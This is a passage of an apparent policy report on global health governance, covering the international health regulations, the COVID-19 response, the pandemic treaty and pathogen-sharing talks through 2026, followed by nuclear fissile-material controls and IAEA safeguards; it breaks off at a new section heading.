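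In late April China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing and began reporting cases daily. In July the WHO announced that transmission had stopped, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. Publicity worked as a kind of enforcement because China already faced losses whether or not it reported cases.

Luck also contributed a good deal to the outcome. People with SARS were most infectious when they were already seriously ill, so hospitals could stop transmission by isolating them. SARS still cost the world economy an estimated $40 billion. The outbreak added urgency to a revision of the regulations that had been under way since 1995. The new text covered any dangerous event, whatever its cause, and allowed the WHO to use unofficial reports.

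### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The WHO first used the new alarm on 25 April 2009, over an H1N1 influenza virus, or "swine flu", that had emerged in Mexico. It declared a pandemic in June. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but later modelling put the first-year toll between 150,000 and 575,000. Most patients had only a mild illness, and many people had expected far worse.

Critics accused the WHO of causing needless fear, and several members ignored its recommendations, according to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly alleged that drug companies might have influenced the decision. The charge was harder to answer because the WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of commercial influence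 but criticised the secrecy and warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

The charge of overreaction seems mostly unfair as a criticism of the April decision, since nobody yet knew how lethal the virus was, and waiting would have used up the time that an alarm is meant to provide. The charge is stronger for later in the year, when the WHO had evidence that most cases were mild but did little to lower expectations.

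Mexico lost trade because it was open about its outbreak. Its exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by over 60%, although people do not catch this influenza by eating pork. Any government watching would have learned that prompt reporting could be expensive even when the disease turned out mild.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

Poorer countries had already found that they could bargain with virus samples. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza samples to a WHO network, which passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers at no charge. Indonesia contributed samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more people there than in any other country by the end of 2007. Its government then discovered that the samples had gone beyond the network without its consent and that companies were patenting modified strains. Indonesians would probably be unable to afford or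 even obtain a vaccine made from their country's samples.

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing virus samples, claiming sovereign rights over them. The United States replied that the revised IHR obliged every country to share data and samples without preconditions. The text of the IHR only weakly supports that claim, because it obliges states to send "public health information", such as laboratory results and case numbers, and its article on notification does not mention samples.

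Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples endangered other countries, because a vaccine needs to match the circulating strain. It also gave Indonesia influence that an appeal for fairness would not have given it. The 2009 pandemic strengthened its argument, because rich countries reserved most of the early vaccine supply and donated doses generally reached poorer countries after the worst had passed.

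In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share viruses that might cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that use the WHO network pay towards its running costs, and those that receive samples sign contracts promising benefits in return. For example, a vaccine maker might agree to set aside 10% of its output in a pandemic for the WHO to distribute, with some doses donated and the rest sold at an affordable price.

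This was the first global agreement to exchange samples for vaccines. It gives a government a reason to share before an emergency, which a legal duty alone had failed to do. The contracts also bind companies directly, so the WHO doesn't have to rely on the goodwill of the states where the factories are. But a government can still block exports from its territory, and no influenza pandemic has yet tested the promises. The framework covers only influenza, and members were still negotiating a comparable arrangement for other pathogens in July 2026, according to WHO (2026).

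### Ebola in West Africa

After arguably moving too eagerly in 2009, the WHO responded far too slowly to Ebola in 2014. The epidemic probably began in a Guinean village in December 2013, and laboratories identified the virus the following March. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the outbreak was out of control. The WHO waited until 8 August to declare an emergency, by which time Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,000 cases and about 11,300 deaths.

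The affected governments share the blame. Lencucha and Bandara report that the three worst-hit countries consistently understated the epidemic for months. Guinea's health system struggled to collect accurate figures, but its government also feared the political and economic effects of releasing them. Tourism fell even in Kenya, thousands of kilometres from the epidemic.

The WHO's own hesitation is harder to excuse. In June 2014, senior officials worried that declaring Ebola an international emergency might anger African governments and harm their economies, according to internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015. The WHO had also cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half after the financial crisis.

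In 2015 a panel commissioned by the WHO and led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reported that the WHO lacked the capacity and culture to run an emergency operation. The panel called the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable and criticised member states for neglecting their own preparations and imposing travel bans. It also proposed an intermediate level of alert, since having only one level encourages officials to wait. *A Critical Appraisal* describes the later reviews as unanimously critical and reports a view among them that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response might have prevented most of the deaths. That is plausible, because each case left unisolated led to others, but a declaration in June would have helped only if money and staff had followed it.

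The WHO's members responded with a contingency fund in 2015 and a new emergencies programme in 2016, but they did not change the incentives against raising the alarm. When Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in 2018, the emergency committee met three times without recommending that the WHO declare an international emergency. The WHO declared one only in July 2019, nearly a year into the outbreak. It defended the delay by pointing to the harm a declaration could do to trade and the economy, the same losses that lead governments to conceal outbreaks.

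### Scores that predicted little

The IHR also require each state to be able to detect, assess and respond to outbreaks. States had until 2012 to build these capacities, and most missed the deadline. They report progress by rating themselves each year on laboratories, surveillance, emergency planning and other functions. In 2019 the average rating was a little over 60 out of 100. Governments have an incentive to overrate themselves, and the WHO can send outside evaluators only if the government invites them.

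Independent scoring was not clearly better at predicting how countries would fare. The Global Health Security Index, which American researchers and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, gave 195 countries an average of 40 out of 100 and ranked the United States first. Within two years, the United States had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and territories and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

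That finding may underrate the scores. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19, and better records of deaths. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop the index, adjusted for age and unrecorded deaths and found that higher-scoring countries did have lower excess mortality. Laboratories and emergency plans probably do help, but a score for having them doesn't show whether a government will use them in time.

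## What did COVID-19 show, and what has been repaired since?

COVID-19 killed far more people than any other outbreak since the WHO's members revised their health regulations in 2005. The WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years, nearly three times the 5.4 million deaths that governments attributed to the disease. The WHO declared an international emergency while almost every known case was still in China, but few governments acted on it.

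### From a leaked notice to a pandemic

On 30 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, sent hospitals an internal notice about a pneumonia of unknown cause. Someone leaked it within hours. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat that day, and the police later reprimanded him for spreading rumours. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December, from a statement on the commission's website and from ProMED, the email network that had helped expose SARS. It asked the Chinese government for confirmation on 1 January. The regulations allow 24 hours for a reply, but China replied on 3 January, reporting 44 patients.

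Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but the national health authority had forbidden them to publish without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had the genome by 5 January. Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, posted it online with Zhang's consent on 11 January, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". The American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine within two days of the posting.

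Officials in Wuhan kept saying they had no clear evidence of the virus passing from person to person, and the WHO repeated this on 14 January. On 20 January a senior Chinese doctor, Zhong Nanshan, confirmed on state television that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly, so Tedros held off declaring an international emergency (PHEIC). China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, after about five million people had left, according to the city's mayor. Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, when countries outside China had confirmed fewer than 100 cases in total.

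Most governments then did little for over a month. On 11 March Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, and by then 114 countries had reported about 118,000 cases. The word "pandemic" had no legal force under the regulations, but it seems to have moved many governments more than the formal emergency declaration had.

### Late news, slow governments and scarce vaccines

In 2020 the WHO's members asked for an outside review. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported in May 2021 that the world could have prevented the disaster. It thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, and called February a lost month. Its proposals included a new treaty and powers for the WHO to publish information without a government's approval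 and to send investigators at short notice.

China bears most of the blame for the late information. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its controls one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had imposed them three weeks earlier. Those figures come from a model and cover only China. They also overstate what an early warning could have achieved, because the virus was spreading before any doctor noticed a cluster. Unlike SARS, it also spread from people who did not yet feel ill.

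But secrecy in Wuhan can't explain what other governments did after 30 January. South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case around 20 January. South Korea approved a commercial test in early February and was testing more than 10,000 people a day by the end of the month. The American disease-control agency sent out faulty test kits, and regulators waited until 29 February to make it easier for other laboratories to use their own tests. Both governments had the same warning and belonged to the World Health Organization. A stricter treaty would probably not have made the United States test sooner.

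Competition for supplies came closest to the cooperation problems that game theorists describe. By April 2020 some 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other goods. Vaccines were scarcer still. Developing one was a best-shot problem, and it went extremely well, with the first authorised doses coming less than a year after Holmes posted the genome. But doses are not a public good, because each can go to only one person. The Belgian government answers to pensioners in Belgium, so it has reason to supply them before nurses in Malawi.

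COVAX, which the WHO set up in 2020 with the vaccine-funding bodies Gavi and CEPI, was meant to get around this by buying vaccines for many countries at once. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about 20% of each participating country's population, but didn't deliver its billionth until January 2022. At the end of 2021, about 9% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with roughly three-quarters in high-income countries. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, and 57% of people in the 92 poorer countries it subsidised had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide.

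Rich governments had placed their own orders before COVAX had much money. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most vaccine exports for several months in 2021 while its own epidemic surged. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that if every country had met COVAX's 20% vaccination target on time, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries than they did.

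### The price of openness

South African scientists identified a heavily mutated variant, later named Omicron, in November 2021, and their government reported it to the WHO on 24 November. Britain banned most travel from six southern African countries within about a day, and the United States followed with restrictions on eight. The WHO had advised against such bans. Dutch laboratories soon found the variant in samples that predated South Africa's report, but neither Britain nor the United States extended its ban to the Netherlands. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing South Africa for its skill at genetic sequencing.

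The same thing happened to India in 1994, and any health minister could conclude that reporting an outbreak is risky. Yet South Africa did report, and quickly. Many of the scientists involved worked at universities and routinely shared their data, which suggests that a government's incentives matter less where it does not control the laboratories. In Shanghai, by contrast, Zhang's laboratory closed.

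China faced milder consequences for obstructing the search for the virus's origin. The WHO's members asked for a study of the origin in May 2020. A joint team of international and Chinese scientists visited Wuhan early in 2021 and judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but it never received the raw data on the first patients, and Tedros said the team had dismissed the possibility too soon. When the WHO proposed a second phase, including audits of Wuhan laboratories, China refused. A later WHO expert group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had withheld early viral sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of work and safety at the city's laboratories.

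The WHO could not compel cooperation. Australia's government called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and the next month China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. China's official reason was unfair pricing, which it had been investigating since 2018, but the timing looked like retaliation. If the virus came from a laboratory, COVID-19 would belong with the Aralsk and Sverdlovsk outbreaks as well as with SARS, but states currently have no way to find out whether it did.

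### A second alarm

The first repair was to the International Health Regulations. The United States proposed a package of changes in January 2022, and other governments brought the total to more than 300. Member states adopted a much smaller set of changes in June 2024, and these took effect on 19 September 2025.

The best-known change is a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It applies to a communicable disease that qualifies as a PHEIC and requires a rapid, coordinated international response. The disease must also have spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and disrupted society or trade, or be at high risk of doing all of these. The director-general declares it by the same procedure as a PHEIC. The members rejected a lower-level early alert, although the lack of one had encouraged delay over Ebola in 2014. Governments ignored the existing alarm in early 2020, so a stronger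 one might help a little, but an earlier one would probably have helped more.

Other amendments require each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and give the WHO a larger role in getting vaccines and medicines to countries that lack them. Poorer countries had asked for a new fund, but the amendments instead created a mechanism for coordinating existing money. A new committee of member states will discuss how well the rules are working, but it cannot penalise anyone. The WHO's emergency advice remains non-binding, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* points out. The director-general may now help the governments involved discuss travel bans with each other, but this would have done little for South Africa in 2021.

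Eleven states rejected even these changes. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve them first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected on political grounds, chiefly sovereignty. The United States had started the process with its own proposals and had wanted a stronger check on compliance. It sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). A pandemic emergency declared now would therefore have no clear legal meaning in the United States, the world's largest economy.

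### What the Pandemic Agreement asks of states

The treaty the Independent Panel wanted took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States dropped out of the talks. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

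Most of the Pandemic Agreement's obligations are weak. Under the text in WHO (2025), governments must strengthen the regulators that approve vaccines, and must adopt policies on attaching conditions to publicly funded research so that poorer countries can get the results. They must "encourage" patent holders to lower their royalties in a pandemic, and promote the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed", which leaves a company free to refuse. The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies many of the obligations. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* notes a clause that denies the WHO any authority to order travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns, or to change national laws. Matthew Kavanagh, a global health specialist at Georgetown University, said in a statement reported by CIDRAP that rich countries had turned some key elements into suggestions.

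The Agreement's firmest promise is that, in a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease available to the WHO as they are produced. Manufacturers would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices. They made around 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so a 20% share would have been 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year. Those doses would also have arrived alongside rich countries' orders instead of after them. This calculation assumes that every manufacturer takes part and that no government blocks exports, as India did. The Agreement leaves the terms of participation to an annex that doesn't exist yet.

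### Samples first or contracts first?

The missing annex covers pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). A country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence, and in return get a claim on the vaccines, medicines and technology that others develop from them. Moon (2026), in *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter*, calls this the search for a "global grand bargain" that could make every country safer. The Agreement already states that access and benefits are "on an equal footing", but governments disagree about what a company must sign and when.

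Developing countries want companies to sign an agreement before they receive any pathogen samples or data. Once a government hands over a sample, it loses its leverage and depends on goodwill, and in 2021 countries that relied on goodwill got vaccines late. The 2011 influenza framework could bind manufacturers because they needed physical viruses from the WHO's laboratories, but a company can now design a vaccine from a sequence file, which anyone can copy. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026), written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, objects that if access to the data is open, nobody can tell who used it or whether they owe anything. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, says Namibia's delegate complained of a draft in which countries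 "shall" share pathogens while the benefits are "options".

Richer countries want sharing to be fast and largely open, and their best evidence is January 2020, when nobody signed a contract before downloading the genome that Holmes posted and vaccine design began at once. Researchers also use many databases under different laws, and Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* argues that no single set of rules could govern them all. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that the European Union's chief negotiator has criticised the demand for contracts as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to.

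*Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the two models before negotiators in July 2026. Under the African countries' "federated" model, national and regional centres would keep the samples and data, and a WHO index would track every user. Manufacturers would have to accept the centre's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" model would create a WHO-run system with some benefit-sharing commitments, but countries could also give pathogens to laboratories outside it on whatever terms they agree. African negotiators fear that companies would use the outside channel instead.

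The two sides are closer than their speeches suggest. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an analysis for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, finds that both models include legally binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated laboratory network. They differ on where the data should be stored and when a user's obligations begin. The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to read sequences anonymously. The argument that speed requires anonymity looks weak. GISAID, the database that collected millions of coronavirus genomes during the pandemic, requires users to register and accept terms, and scientists still shared data through it very fast. Promising a share of future production is a much larger burden than registering, though, and there is a good case for exempting academics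 from it.

Governments also disagree about which discoveries they must report. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *WHO*, another Third World Network report, that many governments, particularly richer ones, want a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU worries that a government might otherwise find something dangerous and keep quiet because nobody is ill yet. Other governments reply that a virus in a remote animal population may threaten no one, and they want to assess the risk before reporting it. One delegate told Ramakrishnan that developing countries would accept no duty to share while richer ones resisted early contracts. Withholding pathogens would endanger the delegate's own country too, but access to them is the only thing these governments have to bargain with.

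A separate set of deals may weaken their position. The United States has signed agreements with 24 countries in Africa and Latin America, which have promised it pathogen samples and data in exchange for about $20 billion in health funding over five years. Moon notes that companies might then get the data from the United States and owe the WHO system nothing. The offer is attractive to a poor country because the money comes now and does not depend on a pandemic. But the WHO system's contracts with companies work only if the companies have few other sources of samples and data, so each country that accepts the offer makes the system less valuable to the rest.

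### A treaty nobody can sign

The negotiators had until May 2026 to finish the annex. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they had ended their sixth meeting without a text and asked for more time. The Assembly gave them until May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 if they finished early, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). The annex was still unfinished after their ninth meeting, from 2 to 13 November, and the target is still May 2027. At that meeting, Algeria repeated for the African countries that access and benefits were "two inseparable pillars", Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The delegates claimed significant progress, including on benefit-sharing within a legally binding system, and scheduled more sessions for January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès"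 en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

Until then, states cannot sign the Agreement, because it opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law. It protects governments from ratifying the Agreement before they know what they would have to give up. But it also lets any government that dislikes the annex hold up the rest of the Agreement, including parts that nobody disputes. Fearon's model of bargaining predicts long delays when states expect to live with the terms for decades, and these talks fit that prediction well. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, governments will still have to persuade their parliaments, and the Agreement takes effect only after 60 states have ratified it, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

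### A smaller WHO and a large epidemic

The American and Argentine withdrawals reduced the WHO's funding as well as its membership. The United States, which dates its exit to 22 January 2026, had been the largest contributor, providing about $1.3 billion in 2022–23. Members approved a 2026–27 budget $1.1 billion smaller than the WHO had proposed in early 2025, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The organisation was projected to lose more than a fifth of its staff between January 2025 and June 2026. The American withdrawal was only part of the cause, since other donors were also cutting health aid. Higher membership fees filled part of the gap and made the WHO somewhat less dependent on any one donor.

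The Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo came in the middle of these cuts. Tedros's quick declaration in May 2026 was a clear improvement on 2014 and 2019. But the number of suspected deaths by then means the virus had been spreading undetected for some time, though nobody has suggested that the government hid it. By November it was the largest Ebola epidemic since the one in West Africa. It is hard to say how much the WHO's losses contributed, because the fighting in Ituri and the lack of a vaccine would have hampered a better-funded organisation too.

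The Pandemic Agreement would have changed little in Ituri even if it had been in force. Its 20% share of production applies only in a pandemic emergency. For a lesser emergency such as this one, the text calls for "options" on access to vaccines and medicines. Health Policy Watch reports that the EU has begun to accept some organised sharing of products in those cases too, which would help Congo once a manufacturer has a vaccine against this species of the virus.

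## How do controls on fissile material work?

A dangerous virus can emerge naturally, but nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material. In *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, Friess, Kütt and colleagues, members of an independent expert group on these materials, call them essential to every type of nuclear explosive. A bomb needs only kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but making those kilograms takes large, expensive plants. Knowledge is much harder to control. Competent physicists in many countries already knew the basic science by 1946, and no government can track or recover every copy of that knowledge.

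### The plan for a single owner

In early 1946 five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, looked for a way to keep atomic energy peaceful. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) pointed out that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. The consultants thought the problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron could also sustain one.

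The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 began as an attempt to design an inspection system, but it concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Much of the work of producing material for power stations is the same as for bombs, so inspectors would often have to judge a government's intentions. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and few able people would want a job that involved questioning staff of every rank and keeping track of scientists, perhaps even students. Inspectors also couldn't look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. And as long as rival governments ran such plants, each would suspect the others and have a reason to cheat first.

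*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. This would make inspection much simpler, because a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would be illegal, whatever its owner claimed to be doing there.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme but added punishment, which they had deliberately left out. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June, Baruch (1946) demanded swift penalties and "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He warned that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. The Authority would have been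 close to a world government for the nuclear industry. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. The United States was sending its soldiers home and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Gromyko's plan would have required it to disarm before states had agreed how to check compliance, whereas Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

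The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* give little sign that he would have traded the bomb away. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Even if the veto had been removed,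 it was unclear how anyone could have punished the Soviet Union without going to war with it.

### The bargain that replaced it

By the time states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s, five of them had the bomb. The treaty left the dangerous plants in national hands, the arrangement that the 1946 consultants had thought unworkable. The other states renounced the bomb and accepted inspections in exchange for promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and of efforts towards disarmament.

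The treaty binds non-nuclear states more tightly than nuclear ones. Inspectors check the promise not to build bombs, but the promise to disarm has no inspectors and no deadline. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Most governments read the treaty as allowing any member to enrich uranium or separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a state can come close to being able to build a bomb without breaking the rules. Many non-nuclear states accepted these unequal terms because they feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted their own.

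Each non-nuclear party must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. As an exception, a state may withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine after making an arrangement with the agency. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks on such arrangements.

### How much, and how soon

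To judge how large a loss matters, inspectors use the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Both figures allow for waste in manufacturing, though some critics consider them too high.

Inspectors also need to detect a loss of material before it can be used in a bomb. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn uranium or plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It would take one to three months starting from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match these estimates, although it may be longer where the agency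 is satisfied that a state has no hidden facilities.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The goal is three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be too late if the missing material was already metal, which can be made into weapon components in seven to ten days.

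### Keeping the books

Safeguards start when a government declares to the IAEA that it has decided to build a new plant. The government also supplies the design so that the agency can choose where to measure. The operator then records every batch of nuclear material that enters or leaves.

Inspectors compare those records with the government's reports and with their own measurements. They weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Spent fuel in a storage pool gives off a faint blue glow, which helps inspectors tell real fuel from dummies. Between visits, cameras record movements and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2025 the agency checked more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

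At an ordinary power reactor, the accounting is mostly counting. Fuel arrives in solid assemblies, and if one is missing, something is wrong. It is harder at a plant that handles powders and liquids, where some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement is slightly off. There the agency uses this equation:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of fissile material, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and finds 217 kg at the end. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. A thief may have taken them, they may be in the pipes, or the scales may be wrong. The difference can also be negative, when the plant seems to have gained material.

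Measurement error is a much bigger problem at large plants. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel each year. Under the IAEA's standard for such plants, which dates from the 1970s, the expected error is 1%. At Rokkasho, that would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

The 1% is a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant that had lost nothing would still show a gap of more than 80 kg, up or down, in about one year out of three. Inspectors who wanted only one false alarm in twenty years would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. A real loss of 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing a loss from the annual books only if it reached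 about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Modern instruments do better than the 1970s standard, and balancing the material accounts monthly would cut the 1% error to under 7 kg per balance. That helps detect a single large theft but is less useful against a long series of small ones, because an instrument that always reads slightly low produces the same error every month. Inspectors at large reprocessing plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring. The 1946 consultants' doubts about inspection look justified for this kind of plant, but among states without nuclear weapons, only Japan has built one on a commercial scale. The expected error at enrichment plants is 0.2%, a fifth as large.

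### Looking for what nobody declared

Inspectors can't find an undeclared plant by checking a state's accounts of its declared nuclear material. Comprehensive safeguards agreements had always covered undeclared material in principle, but inspectors spent their time at declared sites until Iraq's secret programme was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began looking for ways to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol.

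A state that accepts the protocol gives the IAEA much more information about its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit places that hold no declared nuclear material, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory. Enrichment and reprocessing shed microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up completely, and the particles can reveal work that a government never reported.

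If a state has an additional protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. Otherwise, it can conclude only that the state's declared material stayed in peaceful use, the conclusion it drew for dozens of states in 2024. The European Union reported in June 2026 that the agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

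No state has to accept the protocol. By mid-2025 it was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024, and four that had neither. Two of those four, Guinea and Somalia, brought both into force in 2026. Most of the holdouts have almost nothing to inspect, but they include Brazil, which enriches uranium, and Egypt, which is building power reactors.

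### Suppliers, smugglers and thieves

A state that wants a secret plant usually needs foreign equipment, so exporters have a chance to stop it. In 1971 a group of supplier countries, now called the Zangger Committee, began drawing up a "trigger list" of items that members would export only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on the material involved. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines date from 1978. Under these guidelines, suppliers should exercise particular restraint in exporting enrichment plants. A part added later covers dual-use equipment, such as certain machine tools.

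The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not a treaty. Each government applies them through its own export licences, and no one penalises lax members. The guidelines still restrict supply because relatively few countries make the most sensitive equipment, but those countries can also make exceptions for reasons of their own. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some developing countries see the group as a cartel that withholds technology the treaty promised them.

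Private sellers exposed another weakness when a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, partly through companies in countries with weak export laws. In April 2004, soon after the network became public, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to outlaw any attempt by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to account for and guard related materials, and to control their export.

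States are normally bound only by rules they accept, but Resolution 1540 is an exception. The fifteen governments on the Security Council imposed a duty on all the others, including states outside the NPT such as India and Israel. Pakistan, also outside the NPT, was on the Council at the time and voted in favour. Enforcement is weak. A committee collects reports from governments and matches those that need help with those that offer it, but it doesn't inspect anyone and cannot impose penalties itself.

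The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, requires states to guard nuclear material against theft during international transport and to prosecute thieves. In 2005 its parties agreed to extend it to domestic storage and use, but the change took effect only in 2016, when enough of them had ratified it. Each government still decides how much security is enough, and the IAEA sends advisers only when invited. The convention's protection standards apply only to material in peaceful use, which excludes most of the world's highly enriched uranium.

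### The stocks outside the system

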